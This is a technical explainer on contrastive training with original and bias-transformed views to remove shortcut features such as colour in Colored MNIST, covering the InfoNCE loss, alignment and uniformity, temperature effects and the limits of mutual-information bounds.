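# Contrastive Training on Original and Bias-Transformed Views

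## Shortcut features and the idea of pairing two views

Contrastive training on original and bias-transformed views is a way to teach a neural network to ignore a misleading feature of its data. The method pairs each training input with a second version in which the misleading feature changes but everything relevant to the task stays the same. A contrastive loss, a training objective that compares examples with one another, then pushes the network to represent the two versions similarly. Most of the research concerns image classification, but later work applies the same idea to text encoders and to models that score the output of language models.

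The technique is a response to shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a network recognised cows well on grass but failed when they stood elsewhere. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Larger datasets don't solve the problem, because they also tend to show cows on grass.

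### A classifier that learns the colour

The running example is Colored MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the coloured version gives each digit its own colour. Suppose nearly all the 3s are red and nearly all the 7s are green, with a few exceptions in other colours. The task is still to name the digit.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of coloured digits by drawing ten colours at random, pairing each with a digit, and adding a little noise to the colour of every image. They trained a small network (three hidden layers of 100 units) on 60,000 images, 99% of which had the colour paired with their digit. On a test set where every digit appears equally often in every colour, the network got 50.34% right. The same kind of network reached 96.41% when its training images had no link between colour and digit.

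The network's accuracy fell from 77.63% to 35.34% when the share of exceptions in training (digits not in their usual colour) fell from 5% to 0.5%. When Jung, Shim and colleagues (2023) removed the exceptions altogether in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, accuracy dropped to 12.53%. A network that used only colour would score 10% on a balanced test, because one test image in ten has the colour its digit had in training.

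Nam and colleagues investigated why a network picks colour when shape would serve it at least as well. They kept the same kind of biased images but trained the network to name the colour, so the digit became the misleading feature. This barely reduced accuracy, which was 99.97%, compared with 100% after unbiased training. They concluded that a correlated feature harms a classifier only when it is easier to learn than the intended one, and colour is easier to learn than shape.

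The training curves fit this reading. The loss on ordinary images (red 3s, green 7s) fell quickly to almost nothing, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and came down only after the ordinary images were nearly fitted. By then the ordinary images produced hardly any error and so barely changed the network, which had to learn shape almost entirely from the 600 exceptions. A network can also memorise 600 images without learning much about shape.

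*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared showing the network the same exceptions more often with showing it a wider variety of them. Accuracy on Colored MNIST was 67.19% when the exceptions came from a dataset containing only 1% of them and were repeated to fill half of every training batch. It was 77.97% when they came from a dataset with 5% exceptions but filled only 1% of each batch. The second figure is noisy (a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs), and the gap was only about 3.6 points on a harder dataset, but both comparisons favour variety over repetition. The ordinary images are varied, with thousands of red 3s in many styles of handwriting, so recolouring them is an easy way to get thousands of varied exceptions.

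### Signal, bias feature and other attributes

Jung and colleagues write an input as $X = (S, B, O)$. $S$ is the signal, the features that determine the correct answer, here the shape of the digit. $B$ is the bias feature, here the colour. $O$ stands for all other attributes, such as the slant of the handwriting. Given $S$, the label $Y$ doesn't depend on $B$, because colour adds nothing about which digit it is once the shape is known. A good classifier would therefore satisfy $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid S)$. In the training data, however, $B$ alone predicts $Y$ almost perfectly.

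A nuisance feature is any feature that should not affect the answer. Colour and slant are both nuisance features in this task, but only colour correlates with the label in the training set. This correlation makes colour a bias feature, which can act as a shortcut.

A red 3 is a bias-aligned example because its bias feature, colour, has the usual value for its label, so a classifier that relied on colour would get it right. A green 3 is bias-conflicting, and the same classifier would label it a 7. Jung and colleagues call bias-conflicting examples "bias-free", which is a little confusing because a green 3 still has a colour.

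A model that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy if most test images are bias-aligned. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across groups of test images that share a label and a bias value. Colored MNIST has a hundred such groups. Jung and colleagues quote earlier results in which an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.3% in the worst group on the Waterbirds dataset described below.

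### The datasets

Six image datasets recur in the evidence on this method.

- **Colored MNIST** has handwritten digits as its task and colour as its bias, usually with between 0.5% and 5% bias-conflicting examples in training.
- **Corrupted CIFAR-10** consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where each kind mostly comes with its own type of image damage, such as fog, frost or pixelation.
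- **BFFHQ** is a set of photographs of faces in which the task is to tell young from old and the bias is gender: nearly all the young people in training are women and nearly all the old people are men, with 0.5% exceptions.
- **Waterbirds** combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of scenery, so that the type of bird is the task and a land or water background is the bias.
- **MetaShift** groups everyday photographs by their context, and a common version of the task is telling cats from dogs when the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors.
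- **NICO++** contains photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects sorted by setting, such as grass, water, rock or dim light.

Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are artificial, and their makers can set the strength of the bias exactly. Waterbirds artificially combines real birds with real backgrounds. The other three datasets use unaltered photographs, which makes it harder to change the bias feature without changing anything else.

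### Measuring what the colour gives away

Much of the theory of contrastive training uses two quantities from information theory, which Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes, defines as follows. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{1}{p(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

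$$I(B;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B)$$

It is zero when the variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either one.

Take Colored MNIST with all ten digits equally common, 99% of images bias-aligned, and the exceptions spread evenly over the other nine colours. Then for colour and digit:

- in training, $H(Y) = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and $H(Y \mid B) \approx 0.08$, so $I(B;Y) \approx 2.22$ nats;
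- in the balanced test set, $H(Y \mid B) = H(Y) \approx 2.30$, so $I(B;Y) = 0$.

The shape of a legible digit gives the full 2.30 nats in both cases. During training, shape therefore gives only 0.08 nats more information about the label than colour does, and colour is much easier to learn.

The other tool is the data processing inequality, the result that processing a variable cannot add information about another variable. If $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, then $I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$. This holds because knowing both $X$ and $Z$ leaves at most as much uncertainty about $Y$ as knowing $Z$ alone, and once $X$ is known, $Z$ adds no further information about $Y$.

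This applies to any encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation. An encoder can lose information about the digit but can't create any. If recolouring an image also smudges the digit beyond recognition, training can't recover the digit from that image. A version of the inequality also covers pairs of images. When an encoder processes two images separately, their representations can't share more information than the images do.

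### Pairing two views

A view is one version of an input. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for anything the network receives in place of the raw input, such as a cropped copy, a copy with parts hidden, or a shortened recording. Contrastive learning uses two views of the same input. The idea of learning by comparison goes back at least to the 1990s, according to the review *Contrastive Representation Learning* (Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton, 2020), but its present form is more recent.

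van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, paired the earlier part of a signal with later parts of the same signal. For speech, the network had to pick out the true continuation of a clip from a set that also held pieces of other sound. For images, it went down a grid of greyscale patches and did the same for the rows below. The paper introduced the name InfoNCE for the loss.

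The speech results in "Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding" show how the choice of pair determines what a representation keeps. A simple classifier reading the learned representation could identify which of 251 people was speaking 97.4% of the time and the speech sound 64.6% of the time. A voice stays the same throughout a clip, so it helps the model match two parts of that clip. For transcription, though, the voice is a nuisance feature, and the training did not push the model to discard it.

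*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, which makes its pairs by altering images at random. It produces two views of each image in a batch, each with its own random crop, colour change and blur. The two views of one image are a positive pair, and the loss pulls their representations together. All the other views in the batch are negatives, and the loss pushes each view away from them. A batch of 256 images gives 512 views, so each view has one partner and 510 negatives. The loss is low when a view is much closer to its partner than to the negatives.

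The loss acts on the output of a projection head, a small extra network on top of the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that such a head improved the encoder's own representation, and they discarded the head after training.

Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and a tally of the colours is enough to tell many photographs apart, so a network could match crops without recognising anything in them. Chen and colleagues suspected that their network was using this shortcut when cropping was the only change. Stronger random recolouring made the matching harder and improved the representation. When they increased recolouring from weak to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of the encoder rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The same change lowered the accuracy of ordinary supervised training by about a point.

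Random recolouring suits Colored MNIST, where colour is the bias. But random crops and colour changes will not turn a young woman's face into a young man's, or move a bird from a lake to a forest. Later researchers therefore targeted the bias directly. Hong and Yang (2021) used a contrastive loss to pull together images of the same class with different bias features, such as a red 3 and a green 3. This requires bias-conflicting examples in the training set. Jung and colleagues instead trained an image generator to change the bias feature of each image, which works even when there are no such examples.

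In the running example, the positive pair is now a red 3 and a green copy of the same 3. The negatives include many green 7s. An encoder that represents only colour would match the green 3 with the green 7s instead of the red 3, while one that represents the digit's shape can match the two 3s.

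## What the contrastive loss does to a feature that differs between the views

Relying on colour raises the contrastive loss by an amount that depends on how often the two views differ in colour, the temperature, and whether the network needs colour to tell different images apart.

### One training step

Chen and colleagues named their form of InfoNCE NT-Xent, for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". For a view $i$ whose partner is view $j$, it is

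$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views. The embedding $z_i$ is the vector the projection head produces for view $i$. The function sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling each to length one. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity. The sum covers every view except $i$, so it includes the partner of $i$ and $2(N-1)$ negatives.

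With recoloured copies as partners, a training step goes like this:

1. Take $N$ images and make a recoloured copy of each.
2. Run the encoder on all $2N$ views to get a representation $h$ of each one.
3. Run the projection head on each $h$ to get the embedding $z$. In SimCLR's standard set-up, $h$ has 2,048 numbers and $z$ has 128.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every two embeddings and divide it by $\tau$.
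5. For each view, exponentiate its $2N-1$ scaled similarities and divide each by their total. This operation, the softmax, gives probabilities that add up to one.
6. Take minus the logarithm of the probability on the view's true partner, average over all views, and adjust the encoder and the head to lower the result.

NT-Xent draws its negatives from both the originals and the copies. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) describes this as a way to make fuller use of the embeddings already in the batch. Including the copies matters for biased data. In Colored MNIST, nearly all the red originals are 3s, so most of the red 7s that make colour a poor guide for matching a red 3 are copies.

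### A red 0 and a green 1

Take a batch of two images, a red 0 and a green 1, at temperature 0.5. Suppose the embedding has one part that encodes the digit and another that encodes the colour, with weight $1-a$ on the digit and $a$ on the colour. Different digits have codes at right angles, and so do different colours. The similarity of two views is then

$$\mathrm{sim} = (1-a)\cdot[\text{same digit}] + a\cdot[\text{same colour}]$$

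where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. An embedding with $a=0$ encodes only the digit, and one with $a=1$ encodes only the colour.

If the partners keep their colour, the red 0 has another red 0 as its partner and two green 1s as negatives. Its similarity is 1 with its partner and 0 with each negative, whatever $a$ is. The loss is therefore $-\log\left(e^2/(e^2+1+1)\right) \approx 0.24$ for every $a$, so it does not penalize encoding colour.

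Now let the partners swap colours. The red 0 has a green 0 as its partner, and its negatives are the green 1 and a red 1. The partner's similarity is $1-a$, the red 1's is $a$, and the green 1's is 0, which gives

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{2(1-a)}}{e^{2(1-a)} + e^{2a} + 1}$$

The loss for one view is 0.24 if the embedding uses only the digit, and it rises steadily as the weight on colour grows. The other three views in the batch have the same loss by symmetry.

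If the transformation mistakenly changes the digit and keeps the colour, the red 0 has a red 1 as its partner. The numbers reverse, and the loss is lowest for an embedding that ignores the digit.

| Weight on colour, $a$ | Partner keeps digit and colour | Partner keeps digit, changes colour | Partner changes digit, keeps colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
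| 1 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.24 |

The contrastive loss doesn't use labels, so it has no term that identifies the digit as the signal. The loss is lower when an embedding encodes features that partners share and negatives don't, so separating signal from bias depends entirely on the transformation.

*Understanding InfoNCE* (Cheng, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses $\mathbb{P}$ for the softmax probabilities. The derivative of the loss is $-(1-\mathbb{P}_{\text{partner}})/\tau$ with respect to the partner's similarity and $\mathbb{P}_{\text{negative}}/\tau$ with respect to a negative's similarity. In the swapped-colour batch, a colour-only embedding of the red 0 puts 79% of the probability on the red 1 and about 11% on each of the other two views. The loss therefore pushes the red 0 away from the red 1, which has the same colour but a different digit, with strength $0.79/0.5 \approx 1.6$, and away from the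 green 1 with strength 0.2.

### Alignment and uniformity

Real batches have hundreds or thousands of negatives, and with that many the loss takes a simpler form. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z \cdot z'\right] + \mathbb{E}_z \log \mathbb{E}_w\left[e^{z \cdot w/\tau}\right]$$

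Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of a positive pair, $w$ is the embedding of a random view, and all have length one. The first term measures alignment and is lowest when the two views in every pair have the same embedding. The second measures uniformity. It is high when embeddings crowd together and lowest when they spread evenly over the unit sphere, if any encoder can achieve that. The difference between the real loss and this limit shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

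Alignment alone is not enough, because an encoder that gives every image the same embedding is perfectly aligned but useless. Wang and Isola trained encoders on the STL-10 photograph collection with different weights on alignment and uniformity, and the encoders collapsed in this way when alignment far outweighed uniformity. They also continued training an encoder that they had first trained with the contrastive loss at a poorly chosen temperature. Its accuracy fell when they trained on either term alone and rose steadily when they trained on both.

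Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, measure the same limit from its lowest possible value, which belongs to an encoder that is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. The excess over that value is

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\tau} + \mathcal{U}, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[z \cdot z']\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the misalignment of the pairs and $\mathcal{U}$, which is never negative, is what remains of the uniformity term. The formula assumes that both views come from the same distribution. Original and recoloured images don't, but NT-Xent pools its negatives from both, and the formula then holds for the pooled distribution.

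The price of colour follows in three steps. Suppose the transformation changes the colour in a share $p$ of the pairs and always keeps the digit. The pairs with changed colour have similarity $1-a$ and the others have similarity 1, so the average is $1-pa$. That makes $\Delta = pa/2$, and the cost of encoding colour is

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\tau} = \frac{pa}{\tau}$$

The penalty grows in proportion to the weight on colour and to $p$, the share of pairs that change colour. For each image, Jung and colleagues pick a target class at random from all the classes, and their generator gives the image the bias that goes with that class. Because the target can be the image's own class, $p$ is about 0.9 with ten digits and about 0.5 with the two age groups of BFFHQ, if the generator works as intended.

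### When colour helps to spread the embeddings

In the swapped-colour batch, moving $a$ from 0 to 0.5 raised the alignment term by $0.5/0.5 = 1$, but the loss rose by only 0.62 because the denominator term fell by 0.38. An embedding that encodes both digit and colour can separate views by either one, so it spreads them better than an embedding that encodes only one.

The same thing happens with many negatives. Consider a large collection in which ten digits and ten colours occur in every combination equally often. A digit-only embedding puts all the images on just ten points, so a tenth of the negatives coincide with any given view. Adding colour splits each of the ten points into ten more. The uniformity term becomes

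$$\log\left(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{(1-a)/\tau}\right) + \log\left(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{a/\tau}\right)$$

Suppose an embedding gives weight $a$ to colour and $1-a$ to the digit, and the transformation recolours a fraction $p$ of the pairs. At temperature 0.5, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the uniformity term of the loss from 0.49 to 0.32 and raises the alignment term by $p$. The embedding that is half colour therefore has a lower loss than the digit-only one when $p$ is below about 0.18. A small weight on colour lowers the loss whenever $p$ is below 0.35.

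A lower temperature penalises crowding more and raises this threshold. At temperature 0.1 the threshold is just under 0.9, and if half of the pairs are recoloured, the loss is lowest with about a fifth of the embedding's weight on colour. Drawing the new colour at random from all ten, including the old one, gives $p = 0.9$, which is above the threshold at every temperature. The digit-only embedding then has the lowest loss, because one view's colour doesn't help to predict the other's.

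Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They describe a transformation by the probability that it turns each feature into each other feature. By their calculation, training drives the softmax probability that pairs feature $i$ with feature $j$ towards

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1 + (n-1)\,c_2}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $c_1$ is the probability that the transformation produces $i$ and $j$ from one source, and $c_2$ is the probability that they meet by chance. If every colour turns into every colour equally often, $c_1$ equals $c_2$ and the target is $1/n$, for red with red as much as for red with green. Separating the colours then gains nothing. In a small synthetic test with three features and known probabilities, the measured values differed from the predicted ones by 0.00003 or less on average, on values of around 0.001.

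The hundred-combination example exaggerates the benefit of encoding colour in one respect, because its embedding can use only digit and colour. A real encoder can also spread images apart by slant or stroke thickness. A recoloured copy keeps both, so encoding them does not worsen alignment and leaves less to gain from encoding colour. The loss removes only what differs between the views, so it may well keep such irrelevant attributes, and it will also keep a shortcut that both views share.

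### Nuisance features under losses with and without negatives

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result about nuisance features that vary independently between the views. Suppose the shared features alone already spread the embeddings almost evenly. Adding a little of the nuisance feature then raises the InfoNCE loss by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, while the possible gain in uniformity lowers it by an amount on the order of the square of the remaining unevenness. The increase is larger, so the loss is lowest with no nuisance feature. The proof doesn't cover shared features that leave the embeddings far from even, such as ten digits mapped to ten points.

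Other training methods use no negatives and instead test whether the embeddings as a whole follow a target distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction). Zhao and colleagues study their own such method, shared Gaussianization, which averages the embeddings of the two views, multiplies the average by a random length, and tests whether the results are Gaussian. Two views that disagree have a shorter average, so a single test detects both misalignment and unevenness. The method has the same ideal solutions as InfoNCE.

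Away from the ideal, the two losses treat nuisance features differently. When the shared features are close to even, nuisance that causes a misalignment of $\Delta$ changes the value of the test by approximately

$$0.048\,\Delta^2 - g\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the rate at which a little nuisance smooths out the remaining unevenness. For small $\Delta$ the penalty, which grows with $\Delta^2$, is much smaller than the gain, which grows with $\Delta$. Unless the shared features are already perfectly even, some nuisance always lowers this loss. Adding a separate alignment term $\alpha\Delta$ fixes the problem if $\alpha$ is larger than $g$.

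They tested this with synthetic data. Each example had a "content", a random point on a sphere in eight dimensions that both views shared, and a "style" of four random numbers drawn separately for each view. A fixed random network mixed the two into an observation of 16 numbers. The researchers then trained the same small encoder with each loss and measured how well another network could predict the style from the embedding and the content. They scored this with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for none, and counted style as present in the embedding when $R^2$ was above 0.02.

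| Training loss | Style left in the embedding ($R^2$) | Uniformity excess $\mathcal{U}$ |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shared Gaussianization | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Shared Gaussianization with alignment term, $\alpha = 0.2$ | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| LeJEPA, $\lambda = 0.01$ | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| VICReg | −0.02 | 1.38 |

LeJEPA combines an alignment term with a Gaussian test on each view, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the test. VICReg combines alignment with conditions on the variance and covariance of the embeddings. InfoNCE was the only loss that both removed the style and came close to an even spread.

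A further experiment separates the effect of the loss from chance differences in training. Halfway through training with InfoNCE, the encoders still carried a trace of style, with an average $R^2$ of 0.03. Continuing with InfoNCE removed this trace, while switching to shared Gaussianization raised the average $R^2$ to 0.14.

For LeJEPA, the outcome also depended on batch size, because its standard implementation multiplies the Gaussian test by the batch size. With $\lambda = 0.03$, the encoders discarded style at batch sizes of 64 and 256 but kept it at 1,024, where $R^2$ was 0.41. Removing a bias with such a method would require readjusting the weight whenever the batch size changes.

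The setup of these experiments favors InfoNCE. The content is spread evenly over an eight-dimensional sphere and the embedding lies on a sphere of the same dimension, so the content alone can satisfy the uniformity term. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on natural images.

### Temperature and batch size

Temperature scales the penalty for encoding colour. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) shows that it also determines how the loss divides its push among the negatives. Lowering the temperature concentrates the push on the negatives most similar to the view. If the embedding of a red 0 still encodes colour, its most similar negatives are other red digits, so a low temperature makes the loss push hardest against those.

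A low temperature works badly with too few negatives. In the swapped-colour batch at temperature 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 for a digit-only embedding and only 0.02 when 30% of the weight is on colour. The partner's similarity is 0.7 and the red 1's is 0.3, so the softmax already gives the right partner a 98% probability, and there is little left to correct. In the formula for many negatives, the alignment term for the same embedding is $0.3/0.1 = 3$. With thousands of negatives, some will show the same digit in similar handwriting, and even a small colour mismatch can then make one of them more similar than the true partner.

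*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* gives a general account of this failure. Once the partner has nearly all the probability, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and learning stalls. At that point the InfoNCE estimate of mutual information has reached its ceiling, the logarithm of the batch size. Rounding error makes this worse, because the software computes the tiny useful differences by subtracting much larger numbers.

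Measurements on ordinary photographs partly agree with this account. In SimCLR's tests on ImageNet, accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.1, at 64.4%, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. Larger batches helped a lot in training runs of 100 passes through the data, but the advantage shrank or disappeared in longer runs, which supply more negatives. These results don't show which temperature removes a bias best, because the tests measured general accuracy on data without a planted shortcut.

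### What the projection head leaves behind

The loss acts on the embedding $z$, while the task normally uses the encoder's output $h$. To compare the two, Chen and colleagues added random rotation, noise and an edge filter to SimCLR's usual image changes during training, then trained small networks to identify, from $h$ or from $z$, which change an image had undergone. In this test, $z$ had the same dimension as $h$.

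Almost no information about rotation remained in $z$. The network predicted rotation with 25.6% accuracy from $z$ and 67.6% from $h$, where chance is 25%. For noise, its accuracy was 59.6% from $z$ and 99.5% from $h$, where chance is 50%. It could still tell colour images from greyscale ones using either, with 97.4% accuracy from $z$ and 99.3% from $h$, compared with 80% for guessing.

A bias feature such as colour can disappear from $z$ but remain in the encoder, which is the part of the network usually kept. Jung and colleagues attach their classifier to the encoder's output, where colour may still be available. They also train the classifier to give the original and transformed views the same label, which discourages it from using colour even if the encoder has kept it.

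## The mutual-information argument and where it stops

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE to learn a representation that captures what the parts of a signal have in common and drops noise confined to one part. They reasoned that minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the representations of the two views. By the data processing inequality, that information can't exceed what the views share, so an encoder that raises the mutual information far enough must capture the shared content. For a red 3 and its green copy, the shared content is the shape of the digit.

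Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) extended the argument beyond speech and images to text encoders in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*. In their account, a hidden word and the sentence around it are two views of one text, and the training objective of the text encoder BERT is a case of InfoNCE with the whole vocabulary as candidates.

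The bound is a theorem guaranteeing that an encoder with a low loss has kept at least a certain amount of the information the views share. It doesn't guarantee that the encoder has dropped any information, and the bias-transformed view is meant to make it drop the colour.

### Deriving the bound

Take one view with representation $z$ and a list of $N$ candidates $z'_1, \dots, z'_N$. One candidate is the true partner, a draw from $p(z' \mid z)$. The other $N-1$ are independent draws from the overall distribution $p(z')$. The notation puts the partner first, but the model doesn't know its position. With a score $s$, which in NT-Xent is the cosine similarity divided by the temperature, the loss is

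$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(z,z'_1)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(z,z'_k)}}\right]$$

The bound follows in five steps.

1. Let $r_k = p(z'_k \mid z)/p(z'_k)$, which is how much likelier candidate $k$ is as the partner of $z$ than as a random draw. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability that candidate $k$ is the partner is $r_k / \sum_j r_j$.
2. No other probabilities give a lower average loss than the correct ones. So $\mathcal{L} \ge \mathcal{L}^*$, where $\mathcal{L}^* = -\mathbb{E}[\log (r_1/\sum_j r_j)]$.
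3. Adding $\log N$ splits this into two terms: $\log N - \mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}[\log r_1] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j\big]$.
4. The term $\mathbb{E}[\log r_1]$ is the mutual information $I(z;z')$, because the average of this logarithm equals $H(z') - H(z' \mid z)$.
5. The term with the sum can't be negative. The average $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j$ compares the probability of the whole list when it hides one partner with its probability when it hides none. The mean logarithm of that comparison, over lists that do hide a partner, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never below zero.

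Together these give

$$I(z;z') \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}$$

The original derivation by van den Oord and colleagues relied on an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first exact proof, which did not need the approximation.

### The ceiling

The probability assigned to the partner is at most 1, so the loss is at least 0 and the bound is at most $\log N$. With 256 candidates, the bound is at most $\ln 256 \approx 5.55$ nats, however much information the two views share. A bound of 20 nats would require about 485 million candidates.

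The bound can also underestimate the mutual information when the ceiling is high enough. Suppose the two representations share only the digit, which takes ten equally likely values, so their mutual information is 2.30 nats. With ten candidates the ceiling is also 2.30 nats, but at least one of the nine negatives will often show the same digit as the partner. Even a perfect model can't tell such a negative from the partner, so its bound is only 1.77 nats. With 256 candidates, its bound is 2.28 nats.

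*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gap arises because InfoNCE is a tight bound on a different quantity, which amounts to how much the list of candidates reveals about the partner's position. That quantity approaches the mutual information as the list grows but stays below it for any finite list, unless the two views are independent.

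In Colored MNIST, nearly all of the 60,000 training images differ in handwriting, so an image and its recoloured copy share about $\ln 60{,}000 \approx 11$ nats, enough to pick that image out of the whole set. A loss near zero over 256 candidates guarantees only about half of that, $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ nats, and doesn't determine which information makes up that half. Much of it could be slant and stroke thickness.

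A better estimator would not remove the ceiling. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit for every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from samples and must hold for any distribution. If the method's bound is correct at least 99% of the time, then with $N \geq 50$ sample pairs the bound is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats, with probability at least 0.96. For a million pairs, that is about 33 nats.

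The proof relies on rare values. A sample of $N$ items from an enormous set of rare values will probably contain no repeats. But a much smaller set, with on the order of $N^2$ values, would also produce almost no repeats, for the same reason that a small group of people rarely includes two with the same birthday. We can't tell the two cases apart from the sample, so a method that is safe in both can't report more mutual information than the smaller set allows. This limits how much anyone can certify about an encoder, though the encoder may still hold more.

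Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, raise the InfoNCE ceiling by splitting the task. They hide part of one view, for instance by masking some pixels, and train the model to find the partner from the masked version. They then train it to find the partner from the full view, among candidates that are hard to tell apart from the partner using the masked version alone. Each part can estimate up to $\log N$ nats, so $M$ parts can estimate up to $M \log N$. The method recovered more of the true mutual information on synthetic data and gave better representations for images and dialogue.

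### Tighter bounds and worse representations

Raising the ceiling helps only if more information makes a better representation. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on MNIST in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They used the top and bottom halves of each image as the two views and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the encoded top half. A linear classifier gets about 85% right from the raw pixels of that half.

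In one experiment the researchers used invertible encoders, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from their output. The mutual information between the two halves is therefore at its maximum for every setting of the weights. Training with InfoNCE could not increase it, yet digit accuracy still rose. The researchers also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell below what it reaches on raw pixels, while the mutual information stayed at its maximum. Similarly, a losslessly compressed image file contains everything in the image but is nearly useless to a linear classifier.

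Another experiment varied the critic, the function that scores a pair of representations (the $s$ of the derivation). A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound. Tschannen and colleagues compared three critics: a bilinear one, one that passes each representation through a small network before comparing them, and one that feeds both representations into a single network. The critic with the single network gave the tightest value of a bound closely related to InfoNCE, but its encoder was barely more accurate than raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the loosest value and the best accuracy.

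They also forced two kinds of encoder, a convolutional network and a fully connected one, to reach the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoder was clearly more accurate, although both kinds reach about 94% when trained directly on labels. So two encoders with the same bound can differ a lot in usefulness.

The result most relevant to bias removal came from adding the same random noise to both halves of each image. An encoder that maximises mutual information should keep this noise, because both views contain it. The network at first copied its input almost unchanged but became steadily harder to invert during training, which suggests that it was suppressing much of the noise. InfoNCE discards some shared content in practice, though the theory doesn't explain why.

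The derivation also assumes that the negatives are drawn independently, which is not true of many successful systems. Tschannen and colleagues showed that with dependent negatives the InfoNCE estimate can exceed the true mutual information, so it is no longer a lower bound. Yet in the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, taking negatives from the same speaker as the positive pair slightly raised the accuracy of speech-sound recognition, from 64.6% to 65.5%. This is probably because the model can't use the voice to identify the positive when every candidate has the same voice.

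Tschannen and colleagues suggested that metric learning offers a better explanation. Metric learning is an older line of work that trains a network to place matching items closer together than mismatched ones. When one encoder handles both views and the critic is a dot product, InfoNCE is the same as an existing metric-learning loss. On this view, a simple critic helps because it forces the encoder to arrange its outputs so that plain distance is meaningful.

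Ryu and colleagues later tested this more directly by repairing InfoNCE as an estimator. They added one more possible answer, that none of the candidates is the partner. The repaired loss tracked the true mutual information much more closely on benchmarks with Gaussian data, MNIST images and text, but it made little difference as a training objective. An image encoder trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 65.98% accuracy with ordinary InfoNCE and 65.74% with the repaired version. A variant that judges one candidate at a time reached only 61.69%, so comparing many candidates helped even though more accurate estimation did not.

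### Ten digits and ten colours

A small calculation shows how the objective affects a bias feature. Suppose there are ten equally likely digits, and every original image has the colour paired with its digit. The table gives the mutual information, in nats, between the representations of an original and its partner, for three encoders and three ways of making the partner.

| What the encoder reads | Partner keeps its colour | Partner's colour redrawn at random | Partner's colour changed by a fixed rule |
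|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Digit only | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Digit and colour | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

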